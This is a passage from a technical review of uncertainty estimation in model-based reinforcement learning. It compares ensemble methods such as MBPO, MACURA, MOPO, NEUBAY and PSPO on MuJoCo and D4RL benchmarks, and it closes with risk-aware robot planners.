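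MBPO does not compute an uncertainty score, but its ensemble can still limit model exploitation. If one of seven members overestimates the value of an action by 7 points and the others are right, training the policy on randomly chosen members reduces the average overestimate to 1 point.

The model also lets the agent make more updates per real step. Repeated updates on the same few real transitions make value learning unstable, but a model can supply new transitions for each update. In Frauenknecht and colleagues' experiments, MBPO made 10 to 30 updates per real step and plain SAC made one. MBPO's policy and value networks also had 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer, compared with 256 for SAC. The quality of the model therefore only partly explains why model-based agents learned faster in these comparisons.

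### Filtering simulated data by disagreement

M2AC adds its ranking by disagreement to this design. In ten-step rollouts, Pan and colleagues keep the most certain 45% of transitions from the first step and the most certain 5% from the last. They also subtract a small uncertainty penalty from the rewards.

Pan and colleagues ran M2AC and MBPO with the same network architectures and training settings, using rollouts of 1, 4, 7 and 10 steps. The two performed about equally with one-step rollouts. With longer rollouts, MBPO's returns fell rapidly, while M2AC's sometimes improved. M2AC also matched the best model-free method with about a fifth of the data. These results suggest that a disagreement score matters little when rollouts are very short and becomes useful when they are long enough for errors to accumulate.

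A milder approach is to keep every transition but give uncertain ones less weight. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, multiply each simulated transition's loss by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,T \hat V}} + 0.5$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the members' means and $T$ is a tuned constant. The weight is 1 if the members agree and never falls below 0.5, so even a wildly uncertain transition counts half as much as a certain one. The same variance serves as a bonus when the agent acts in the real environment. The agent generates several variations of its preferred action and picks the one with the highest sum of expected return and bonus. Yao and colleagues report higher returns than SAC and MBPO.

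MACURA ends a rollout when disagreement crosses a threshold. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared it with MBPO, M2AC and SAC on five MuJoCo robots, with five runs each. MACURA learned faster than the other model-based methods on most tasks, especially on the humanoid and the four-legged ant, and its final performance matched or exceeded SAC's.

Part of this advantage came from exploration noise. In the main comparison, MACURA added pink noise, which is random but correlated from one step to the next, to its actions, while MBPO and M2AC added none. When MBPO also used pink noise, it was competitive with MACURA on some robots, though it needed a rollout schedule tuned for each one. When no method used exploration noise, MACURA still did best on most tasks.

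The comparison also casts doubt on M2AC's advantage. M2AC had no public code, so Frauenknecht and colleagues wrote their own version. They spent more effort tuning it than they spent on any other method, but could not make it stable, and it generally did worse than MBPO. The replication is not neutral, because they were testing a competitor to their own method, but it does show that M2AC's results depend on implementation details.

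They also changed one part of MACURA at a time on the humanoid:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank transitions and keep a fixed share, as in M2AC | Substantially lower return |
| Fix the threshold instead of adapting it | Unstable learning |
| Use the one-against-the-rest score | Return of about 7,000, then collapse |
| Use the variance of the means | Learns, but less well |
| Use the total variance | Learns, but less well |
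| Fix the number of updates per step | Moderately lower return |
| Remove exploration noise | Substantially lower return |

The choice of score clearly affects learning, but MACURA could still learn with the total variance, which adds predicted noise to disagreement. It therefore did not strictly need to separate the two on this task.

### Longer rollouts with Infoprop-Dyna

Infoprop-Dyna is MBPO with Infoprop rollouts, which remove the ensemble members' disagreement from the simulated states and end when the model has lost too much information. Frauenknecht and colleagues reported in 2025 that it performed at least as well as MACURA on HalfCheetah, the walker, the hopper and the ant. It clearly outperformed MBPO and needed far fewer real steps than SAC. They took the results for the other methods from the MACURA paper. Infoprop-Dyna's stopping limits, unlike MACURA's, did not have to be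 tuned for each robot.

The method's rollouts were, on average, considerably longer than those of earlier methods on every robot except the ant, where they became shorter during training. The researchers attribute this to the model overfitting its earliest data and then generalising poorly.

Infoprop-Dyna also produced more realistic simulated data. Its values for one of the hopper's state variables closely matched those in the real data throughout training, while MBPO and MACURA produced severe outliers. When all three methods simulated up to 100 steps, MACURA's data started well but deteriorated, because its rule checks only one step at a time.

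More accurate simulated data did not always produce a better agent. On the hopper, Frauenknecht and colleagues varied the percentile used to set the limit on information lost in a single step. The strictest limit, the 97th percentile, produced the most accurate data but unstable returns. The loosest, the 99.99th, led to steadier learning than the standard 99th. They suspected that the agent was overfitting to its simulated data. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the policy and value networks, made learning stable even with the strictest limit.

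The humanoid showed a similar problem. Returns became unstable towards the end of training, although the simulated data still resembled the real data. The value network's error spiked at the same time, and more updates per step made the instability start earlier. MACURA had also become unstable when its threshold was too strict. Even with its usual settings, MACURA became unstable on HalfCheetah when training continued from 400,000 to 1,000,000 real steps, as did MBPO. Return is therefore a poor measure of how good an uncertainty estimate is, because it also depends on how well the agent learns from the data and on when training stops.

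### What deterministic tasks cannot test

A standard MuJoCo task may start from a slightly random position, but it is deterministic after that, so a correct estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would be zero everywhere. Any variance the networks predict comes from their own misfit, for example at the moment a foot hits the ground.

High returns on deterministic tasks cannot show that a method has separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that adds predicted variance to ensemble disagreement and treats the sum as epistemic uncertainty is correct on these tasks, because they have no noise. An agent that separates the two may do worse, because it mistakes some of the model's error for noise. Infoprop, for instance, keeps the predicted variance in its rollouts to represent the environment's randomness, but the hopper has none. Yao and colleagues name noise as one of two sources of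 model error and then define the environment as deterministic.

Four of the studies add real noise.

| Study | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | On actions, up to 20% of their range | Probabilistic ensembles beat deterministic networks |
| Pan and colleagues | On actions, standard deviation 0.05 to 0.2 | M2AC beats MBPO |
| Frauenknecht and colleagues (MACURA) | On actions, standard deviation 0.05 to 0.2 | MACURA beats MBPO and M2AC |
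| Sharma and Precup | On observations | Exact averaging beats sampling and mean predictions |

Chua and colleagues added random noise to each chosen action, which the agent could not predict. Probabilistic ensembles earned more reward than deterministic networks, and did so more consistently. In a more detailed test on the cart and pole, the noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the action range. Consistent performance there generally required both a probabilistic ensemble and a planner that propagated the ensemble's uncertainty through its predictions. Predicting variance therefore helps when the dynamics are noisy. But PETS averages over both kinds of uncertainty, so the test provides little evidence about the value of separating them.

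Pan and colleagues added noise to HalfCheetah and the walker, and measured returns after only 25,000 and 50,000 real steps. HalfCheetah's actions run from −1 to 1, so their strongest noise was also 10% of the range. MBPO's returns fell sharply as the noise increased, and on the noisy walker it learned almost nothing. Noise affected M2AC much less, although its returns on the walker also fell with longer rollouts. Both methods used the same kind of probabilistic ensemble, so the difference came from how M2AC used the ensemble's disagreement. MACURA later did better than both on HalfCheetah at all three noise levels.

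One of Pan and colleagues' ablations comes close to testing whether it helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On HalfCheetah with the strongest noise, they replaced the one-against-the-rest disagreement score with the negative log-likelihood of each simulated transition under the whole ensemble's prediction, which rises with noise as well as with disagreement. With the members merged into a single normal distribution, this score averages 1.77 in state A and 1.78 in state B, so it does not distinguish a noisy state from an unfamiliar one. The agent did worse with it than with the disagreement score. This is some evidence that the separation helps, but it comes from one robot early in training, and the disagreement score was unreliable in the MACURA experiments.

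All three studies with noisy actions used the same noise standard deviation in every state, which makes separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty less important than it would be for the delivery robot. If noise adds about the same amount to the predicted variance everywhere, total uncertainty and disagreement rank states in the same order. A stronger test would make some familiar places noisy and leave some unfamiliar places noise-free, like the slippery corridor and the unvisited room.

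In their 2026 experiments, Sharma and Precup added noise to the observations. As the noise increased, their agent kept learning stably, while agents that averaged over sampled next states or used only the mean prediction got worse. They attribute this stability to averaging over next states exactly, since drawing more samples did not give the same robustness. Their formula uses only the total variance, so the result supports using uncertainty in planning but not separating it into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

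### Other reasons why ensembles may help

An ensemble can improve control even if the planner doesn't use the disagreement between its members. The squared error of the members' average prediction is lower than their average squared error by the variance of their predicted means, which is 2.00 in state B wherever the robot ends up. A planner that simulated only the average prediction would get this benefit without estimating uncertainty.

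The PETS experiments partly support this explanation. Chua and colleagues compared trajectory sampling with several alternatives, including one that passes only the mean prediction forward. The type of model affected performance more than the way the planner handled uncertainty, and the more elaborate methods brought only minor gains. The main exception was the noisy cart and pole, where the planner needed to propagate uncertainty.

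Averaging does not explain why a single network with a predicted variance ranked above an ensemble without one. The variance may have helped by smoothing out the evaluation of plans. Random variation in the simulated states makes a plan look worse if it succeeds only along one exact path, which is often how a plan exploits a model error. To have this effect, the variance must be large enough in roughly the right places, but it does not have to equal the environment's noise. In a deterministic simulator, where that noise is zero, the variance should be larger.

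Neither explanation accounts for the results of filtering. MBPO and M2AC both average over similar ensembles and draw random members, yet only M2AC coped with long rollouts in Pan and colleagues' tests. Disagreement seems to carry useful information about where the model is wrong. But filtering also changes the length of the rollouts and the mix of states in the training data, and either change could help by itself. A direct control would discard the same number of transitions at random, but neither the M2AC nor the MACURA ablations include one. The closest substitute is a MACURA ablation that changed the score but kept the stopping rule. Learning collapsed with the one-against-the-rest score and stayed stable with the geometric Jensen-Shannon score, so stopping rollouts early was not enough without a reliable score for choosing which ones to stop.

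## Experiments on learning from fixed datasets

An agent that keeps collecting data eventually finds the model errors it exploits, because it acts on its plans, records what happens and retrains the model on the result. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot do this because its dataset is fixed. If the delivery robot learns only from last year's logs and its model wrongly predicts a fast route through the unvisited room, further training on those logs will not reveal the mistake.

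The agent's value estimates have the same weakness. The agent learns the value of an action from the reward plus the estimated value of the action it would take next, which may not appear in the data. If that estimate is too high, the agent cannot correct it by trying the action, and training carries the error, called value overestimation, back to the values of earlier states. Most offline methods guard against both problems with pessimism, but they differ in what they apply it to.

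### Separate weights for ignorance and noise

In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues tested their risk criterion on recorded data from two simulators. The criterion adds a penalty to the average cost, with weight $\beta$ on epistemic uncertainty and weight $\gamma$ on aleatoric uncertainty. They used their Bayesian neural network with latent inputs rather than an ensemble.

The first simulator, the industrial benchmark, imitates a plant with three adjustable settings. The 30,000 recorded transitions came from a controller that tried to keep two of the settings between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the data missed most of the operating range. To evaluate a policy, the researchers sampled 50 networks from the approximate posterior and simulated 25 rollouts of 100 steps with each. With 25 rollouts per network, only 4% of the noise variance remains in the epistemic estimate.

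They then ran each policy in the simulator itself and measured its average cost and its model bias, which is the squared difference between the real and predicted average cost, summed over the steps. A policy that ignored risk did badly on both measures, and in one example its real costs diverged from the predicted ones after about 20 steps. Raising $\beta$ reduced the bias, but beyond some point it also raised the average cost. Setting $\gamma = 0$, which penalises only epistemic uncertainty, gave the best trade-off between bias and cost. Penalising noise as well made the results worse. A simpler method, which measured risk by the distance to the nearest recorded state, showed a similar pattern but a worse trade-off.

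The second simulator modeled a wind turbine. The data were about 5,000 transitions from a controller that rarely deviated from its neutral action, and the wind made the outcomes highly random. A noise weight of 7.5 gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the noisy states are those where turbulence strongly affects the average cost.

Neither measure directly rewards steady costs, so avoiding noise must have helped the turbine indirectly. The paper's explanation is plausible, but with so little data, the network's noise estimate may instead have included some epistemic uncertainty. A penalty on noise would then have compensated for the inaccurate split. In either case, the best weights differed between the two tasks, and an agent that used only total uncertainty could not have weighted the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The control results appear only as plots, and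 an ensemble might not reproduce them.

### MOPO and MOReL in practice

Two years later, MOPO and MOReL brought probabilistic ensembles to offline learning, each with a single measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually test such methods on D4RL, a public collection of recorded datasets. For the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a policy that performs about a third as well as an expert. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" is an equal mix of medium and expert data. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

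MOPO follows MBPO but subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward. It trains seven networks, generates transitions with the five that predict best on held-out data, and computes the penalty from all seven:

$$u(s,a) = \max_b \lVert \sigma_b(s,a) \rVert$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the vector of standard deviations that member $b$ predicts for the state variables, and the double bars denote its Euclidean norm. Yu and colleagues chose the penalty weight and the rollout length for each environment, trying only 1 and 5 for both. The theorem behind MOPO would give a weight of 99 at a discount of 0.99, but it assumes a different score.

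MOReL uses four networks, both to simulate transitions and to compute the largest distance between their predicted means, which it compares with a threshold.

Lu and colleagues list average reported scores of 36.7 for MOPO and 64.4 for MOReL on twelve D4RL datasets. The gap exaggerates the difference between the methods, because MOReL used a later version of the datasets in which the recorded behaviour was better. MOPO's results were also very uneven. It scored 35.4 on HalfCheetah's random data, far more than the policy that produced the data, but only 23.7 on Hopper's medium-expert data, half of which came from an expert policy.

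### How well the penalties track model error

MOPO penalises predicted noise and MOReL penalises disagreement, although in the theory behind both, the penalty should be based on the model's actual error. Lu and colleagues measured how closely six scores follow that error. In their first test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and evaluated it on data that other policies had collected with the same robot.

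In their second test, they looked for errors of the kind that a policy exploits. They trained policies in the model without any penalty and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They recorded the states and actions from these policies' rollouts in the model, loaded each state-action pair into the MuJoCo simulator, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared error.

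| Score | Other data, HalfCheetah | Other data, Hopper | Exploiting policies, HalfCheetah | Exploiting policies, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Total variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variation in log-likelihood (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
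| One member against the rest (M2AC) | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The scores in the first four rows follow the error fairly well and differ little from one another. On HalfCheetah, all four do noticeably worse against exploiting policies, which is when an offline agent needs them. M2AC's score is almost useless here, as it was on the pendulum. Lu and colleagues suggest that M2AC's score suits the smaller datasets of online learning, and that scores based on each member's full distribution depend too much on how accurate that distribution is.

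A penalty must also have the right size, because the agent subtracts it from the reward. On Hopper, with data from other policies, the linear correlation with the error was 0.59 for total variance and 0.41 for MOPO's score, whose values tended to bunch at one extreme. When values bunch like this, the agent can rank two errors correctly and still penalise them almost equally.

Large errors were rare and came in spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could flag them. With total variance, a transition among the 1% with the largest errors scored higher than an ordinary one 93% of the time. But the average precision was only 0.27, compared with 0.01 for random flagging, so most flags would be false alarms at a typical threshold.

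The same scores were worse at detecting transitions far from the recorded data than at detecting those with large errors. Total variance ranked a transition from the most distant 10% above a nearer one 78% of the time, and ranked a transition from the 10% with the largest errors above one with a smaller error 90% of the time. The lower sensitivity to distance is an advantage if the model generalises correctly, because the agent can then learn from simulated experience outside the recorded data. A method that penalises every unfamiliar action would lose that benefit.

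### Why a noise estimate worked as a penalty

These simulated robots are noiseless, so MOPO's score, nominally an estimate of noise, reflects how poorly the networks fit the dynamics. The fit is worse where the dynamics are hard to learn, so the predicted variance tracks the error almost as well as disagreement between ensemble members does. Taking the largest predicted variance across the ensemble also captures some disagreement, because members may predict very different variances in regions where they have seen no data.

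Combining both kinds of uncertainty worked slightly better than MOPO's or MOReL's score. Lu and colleagues did not test the variance of the means alone, so their comparison does not show how much adding the predicted variance helps.

With real noise, MOPO's penalty could be harmful, because it might be higher in the familiar slippery corridor than in the unvisited room.

The predicted variance is not always useful, even without deliberately added noise. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) adapts DreamerV2, a latent dynamics model, to learn from recorded images with a seven-member ensemble. It reports that the members' average variance was uninformative, so the method uses only the disagreement between their means. The method also limits rollouts to five steps, which leaves less time for the drift Berger and colleagues found, in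 which latent disagreement falls while the error grows.

### Longer rollouts and better settings

Lu and colleagues then asked how much of MOPO's weakness came from its settings. They replaced its penalty with the total standard deviation and extended its rollouts to 20 steps. An automatic rule adjusted the penalty weight during training, so they could use a single configuration for every dataset. This version scored 49.0 on average, compared with 34.2 for their own runs of MOPO with settings chosen for each environment.

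An automatic search over the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of ensemble members raised the average to 65.2. The improvement over MOPO was statistically significant on nine of the twelve datasets. The search chose total variance or its square root nine times and MOPO's penalty three times. It never chose MOReL's penalty, the only one of the six based purely on disagreement between means. The best rollout lengths ranged from 5 to 47 steps.

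On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, the search kept MOPO's penalty but changed other settings, using twelve ensemble members instead of seven, rollouts of 43 steps and a penalty weight of 39. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8, so MOPO's poor result there is weak evidence about whether a noise estimate makes a good penalty.

Long rollouts were possible partly because errors could fall as well as rise along them. Lu and colleagues saw the error spike and then fall as the rollout returned to states where the model was accurate. But they measured the error of each step separately, starting from the state the model had reached, so the test doesn't show how small errors accumulate. This accumulation matters less for training a policy on individual transitions than for predicting the outcome of a whole plan.

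### Adversarial models, inconsistent values and a single risk measure

Later methods build pessimism into the agent in other ways. RAMBO, which Marc Rigter and colleagues published in 2022, turns training into a game between the policy and the model. The policy tries to increase its predicted return, and the model changes to reduce it while still having to fit the recorded transitions. Written with $\eta_m(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under model $m$, the idealised problem is

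$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \eta_m(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains the models that agree with the data. In effect this is pessimistic about ignorance but neutral about noise. After ten thousand crossings of the slippery corridor, the model must keep the chance of a slip near 10%, whereas in the unvisited room it may predict almost anything that lowers the return.

RAMBO does not need a disagreement score, but its results are uneven. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists an average score of 68.9 for RAMBO on the twelve D4RL datasets. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes results on expert-only data, where RAMBO scored 79.3 on HalfCheetah, 50.0 on Hopper and 1.6 on Walker2d.

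MOBILE, by Yihao Sun and colleagues (2023), measures disagreement in the value of the next state instead of the state itself. For each member it averages the estimated value $V$ over the next states which that member predicts, and then takes the standard deviation across members:

$$u(s,a) = \gamma\, \operatorname{Std}_b\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_b}\left[V(s')\right]\right)$$

with $\gamma$ now the discount again. Suppose every position is worth 50 to the delivery robot, except that beyond 2.5 metres it falls down a staircase and the value is 0. Without the discount, the penalty is about 20 in state B of the earlier example, where the members place the robot anywhere from −1 to 3 metres. In state A, where the members agree on a noisy outcome, the penalty is only about 1. If the floor were flat, both penalties would be zero. MOBILE thus ignores disagreement that makes no difference to the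 agent, much as Depeweg and colleagues do by splitting the uncertainty in the cost. Its average in the table by Ni and colleagues is 80.0.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter et al., 2023) introduces 1R2R, a method that draws possible next states from the whole ensemble and trains the policy mostly on the bad ones. A bad next state may come from noise or from an ensemble member that predicts worse outcomes than the others, so the agent learns to avoid both risk and unfamiliar situations without a separate penalty. Rigter and colleagues report strong results on deterministic benchmarks and better results than earlier methods on risk-averse objectives in noisy environments.

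This approach suits a user who dislikes both kinds of uncertainty equally. Suppose the reward is the position that the robot reaches, and the agent judges an action by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. That average is −1.5 in state A and −1.2 in state B, so the agent slightly prefers B, where its model is probably wrong. With a single risk measure, the agent cannot tolerate noise while avoiding epistemic uncertainty, and the policy that did so performed best on the industrial benchmark.

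Researchers have since used one of Rigter and colleagues' noisy tasks to test other methods. The agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts randomly towards 1.5, so waiting gives a better rate on average but can leave the agent with a worse one. In the recorded data, the trader does nothing 80% of the time and otherwise sells a random share. Unlike the D4RL tasks, this one is properly random. But the rate fluctuates equally strongly at every level and does not react to the agent's trades, so there is little need to distinguish noisy states from unfamiliar ones.

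### Averaging over plausible models

A Bayesian objection to all these methods is that pessimism prepares the agent for the wrong thing. The data leave many models possible, and the real environment is unlikely to be the worst of them. A Bayesian agent maximises its average return over the plausible models, weighted by their posterior probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid \text{data})}\left[\eta_m(\pi)\right]$$

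The best policy for this objective generally needs memory, so that it can use its early observations to identify which of the models it is in and change its behaviour to suit.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The first pays out half the time. The data contain plays of only the first machine, so the ensemble members agree about it and differ about ten times as much on the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine. The Bayesian agent tries the second one briefly and then keeps playing whichever seems better. If ten trials are enough to decide, the Bayesian agent can expect 3 fewer payouts than the first machine's 50 when the second pays out 20% of the time, and 30 more when it pays out 80% of the time.

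The advantage depends on two conditions. A bad trial must do little harm, which is true at a slot machine but not at the top of a staircase. The ensemble's predictions must also include some in which the second machine is better. The data contain nothing about that machine, so the spread in predictions comes from the networks' random initialization.

To apply the idea to robots, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY. It trains 100 networks, draws one for each rollout and keeps it throughout, as in TS∞. The policy and value networks are recurrent, so they remember the episode so far. NEUBAY subtracts no penalty, which leaves it exposed to value overestimation, and it counters this with very long rollouts. After $H$ simulated steps, the learning target for an action's value is

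$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H + \gamma^H\, Q(h_H, a_H)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of the next action $a_H$ given the history $h_H$. At a discount of 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.007 after 500. A long rollout therefore replaces a value estimate that is prone to excess with rewards predicted by the model. This helps only if the model is still accurate at that distance.

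NEUBAY therefore ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It also normalises the signals inside each dynamics network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test on HalfCheetah, the predicted states grew out of control within about ten steps without this normalisation. With it, the rank correlation between disagreement and accumulated error was 0.80, though part of that correlation may arise because both increase with time. The normalisation limits only the size of a prediction, so the prediction can still be wrong.

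On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps and often several hundred. Lowering the limit from the maximum disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile stopped rollouts earlier and reduced the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5. The estimated values also rose far above the real returns. With shorter rollouts, the agent had to rely less on the model and more on its value estimates, which were worse.

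NEUBAY is still cautious in that it never trains on simulated steps beyond the disagreement limit. The dispute is therefore more about how to use epistemic uncertainty than whether to measure it.

### What happens when the penalty returns

Ni and colleagues also added a disagreement penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. They set the penalty's weight relative to the average disagreement in each dataset.

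| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

NeoRL uses the same three robots as D4RL, but its data come from more predictable policies and cover fewer situations. Strong penalties clearly hurt performance. However, the comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version and did not retune them after adding a penalty.

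The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with the best one. On Hopper's random data, a penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2, contrary to the idea that pessimism hurts when the data are poor. These two gains came from different penalty weights.

Memory mattered less than the slot-machine results suggest. A version of NEUBAY that saw only the current state averaged 75.8 on the D4RL robot tasks and 66.8 on NeoRL, where it did slightly better than the full agent. It did far worse only in the maze, where it scored 1.3 and the full agent scored 43.2. Most of NEUBAY's success on the standard robot tasks must therefore come from something other than adapting to the environment after training.

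### Sampling models and staying near the data

Lin and colleagues also reject uncertainty penalties, but their method, PSPO, works differently. They train a pool of 100 networks and draw 10 for the agent to use. PSPO weights each of the ten by how well its predictions agree with the agent's current value estimates:

$$P(m) \propto e^{-\beta F(m)}$$

Here $F(m)$ is the average squared difference between the estimated value of an action and the reward plus discounted next value that model $m$ predicts, and $\beta$ is a constant. The agent trains on transitions from models drawn with these probabilities.

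Lin and colleagues call the result a generalised posterior and distinguish it from an ordinary posterior, whose weights depend on how well each model explains the recorded transitions. If the value estimates are too high, a model whose predictions are too optimistic in the same way will fit them better and gain weight. The paper's convergence theorem guarantees, under strict conditions, that the weights, values and policy converge to a consistent combination, but not that this combination is correct.

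PSPO often weights the models so unevenly that it hardly averages them. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the weights were equivalent to using between 1.3 and 1.8 of the ten models equally, compared with about 7 on Hopper's. Weighting all ten equally lowered the score on every dataset, by 2% to 68%, so selecting models does help, whether or not the weights form a true posterior.

PSPO is also cautious, despite being described as "pessimism-free", because at every step it penalises the policy for differing from the one that collected the data. When Lin and colleagues removed this penalty, the score fell on all 18 datasets, by between 5% and 79%. PSPO's predictions are not pessimistic, since the model's predicted returns stayed above the real ones during training.

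PSPO averaged 91.2 over the 18 datasets, against 88.2 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.06. On the currency task, PSPO earned more than four earlier methods, including MOPO, and did so more consistently. Lin and colleagues do not name 1R2R among the methods compared on that task, and they show the results only as a plot.

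### Where each approach wins

The next table brings together scores from the two papers. The PSPO average covers only the twelve datasets that both papers use.

| Method | Treatment of uncertainty | Walker2d, random | Hopper, medium | Hopper, medium-replay | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalises predicted variance | 7.4 | 62.8 | 103.5 | 70.3 |
| RAMBO | Trains against an adversarial model | 11.5 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 68.9 |
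| MOBILE | Penalises disagreement about value | 17.9 | 106.6 | 103.9 | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | Averages over models, without a penalty | 34.1 | 54.2 | 110.6 | 80.1 |
| PSPO | Samples models, stays near the data | 22.1 | 108.5 | 110.0 | 84.0 |

MOPO's average is almost twice the 36.7 reported earlier, which shows how much scores depend on the dataset version and the implementation. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence. VIPO, the best pessimistic method in the comparison by Ni and colleagues, averaged 83.6, so neither side has a clear overall lead.

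Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality data and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Walker2d's random data, for example, contain no good behaviour to stay close to, so an agent gains by trying behaviour outside the data. Hopper's medium data contain one competent way of moving and little else, so the model is unreliable as soon as the agent moves differently.

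An uncertainty penalty does not reliably help when the data are narrow. It nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on Hopper's medium data, but on HalfCheetah's medium data NEUBAY stayed behind the best earlier methods even with a penalty. On NeoRL, where the data are also narrow, NEUBAY's average fell at every penalty weight. PSPO, which kept its policy close to the recorded behaviour, did well on Hopper's medium data without such a penalty. In the ant maze, where most of the data are narrow, penalties made NEUBAY much worse. Pessimism can work there in another form, since the pessimistic method LEQ averaged 64.9 on six maze datasets, compared with 28.8 for NEUBAY.

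NEUBAY's results also vary more between training runs. On Walker2d's medium data, NEUBAY had a higher average than MOBILE, but its standard deviation was 23.0, compared with 1.1 for MOBILE. Someone who can train and test several agents may prefer the higher average, but anyone who must deploy a single untested agent has a good reason to choose the more predictable method.

### Tuning with returns the agent should not have

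Most of these scores depend on information that a truly offline agent would lack. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real simulator, which they describe as common practice. Lu and colleagues scored 49.0 with a single configuration and 65.2 with individually tuned ones, so tuning raised the score about as much as moving from MOPO to the single configuration did. PSPO depends less on tuning because it used the same weighting constant for every task.

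A hospital or factory that turns to offline learning because experiments are dangerous cannot try dozens of policies to find the right penalty weight. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing settings by testing policies on the learned models instead. That would keep the procedure offline, but if all the models share an error, policies that exploit it would score higher in the test.

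## Safety filters and physical robots

A physical robot with a wrong model can damage itself or injure someone, whereas the agents in the experiments described so far lost only simulated reward. Most methods designed for this risk have still run only in simulation.

### Seeking disagreement and avoiding noise

PETS estimates both kinds of uncertainty but plans only for the average reward. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) changed its planner to seek epistemic uncertainty and avoid noise. Their method for separating the two, PETSUS, estimates noise by simulating trajectories that switch ensemble members at every step, as TS1 does, and averaging the variance that the members predict. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it simulates one noise-free trajectory per member and measures how much the members' predicted means and variances differ at each step.

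Because PETSUS also compares the variances, it detects disagreement about noise. In state C of the earlier example, where the members predict the same mean but different variances, the law of total variance gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero, while the PETSUS estimate is 1.5. But adding the differences in mean and variance mixes units, so their relative weight depends on the scale of the state.

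The planner, called RAZER, chooses the actions that minimise

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left( c_t + w_A \sqrt{\text{aleatoric}_t} - w_E \sqrt{\text{epistemic}_t} + w_S\,[P_t > \delta] \right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the average predicted cost at step $t$ and $H$ is the horizon. The weight $w_A$ makes the planner avoid noise, and $w_E$ makes it seek disagreement while collecting data. The last term adds a very large penalty $w_S$ if $P_t$, the predicted probability of breaking a safety constraint at step $t$, exceeds a limit $\delta$. RAZER computes $P_t$ from a normal distribution fitted to all the simulated states, so it includes both kinds of uncertainty. Vlastelica and colleagues consider separating them undesirable here, because a fall does the same damage whatever the source of the uncertainty.

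The limit gives less protection than $\delta$ suggests. It applies to each step separately, so a 20-step plan with a 5% risk at every step would pass, although its total risk would be 64% if the steps were independent. Switching ensemble members at every step, as TS1 does, also understates the risk from errors that persist across steps. If a staircase begins 23 metres along the long hall of the earlier example, TS1 gives a probability of about 0.04% that the delivery robot has reached it after 20 commands, compared with about 20% if each trajectory keeps the same member throughout.

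Vlastelica and colleagues tested the planner on four simulated tasks. In BridgeMaze, an agent must cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest route has walls, another has none, and strong winds sometimes blow the agent off the shortest. Only one part of the maze is noisy, unlike in the MuJoCo tests that added the same noise everywhere. PETS found one route and explored little else. The agent explored much more of the maze, on average over five runs, when it received a bonus for disagreement.

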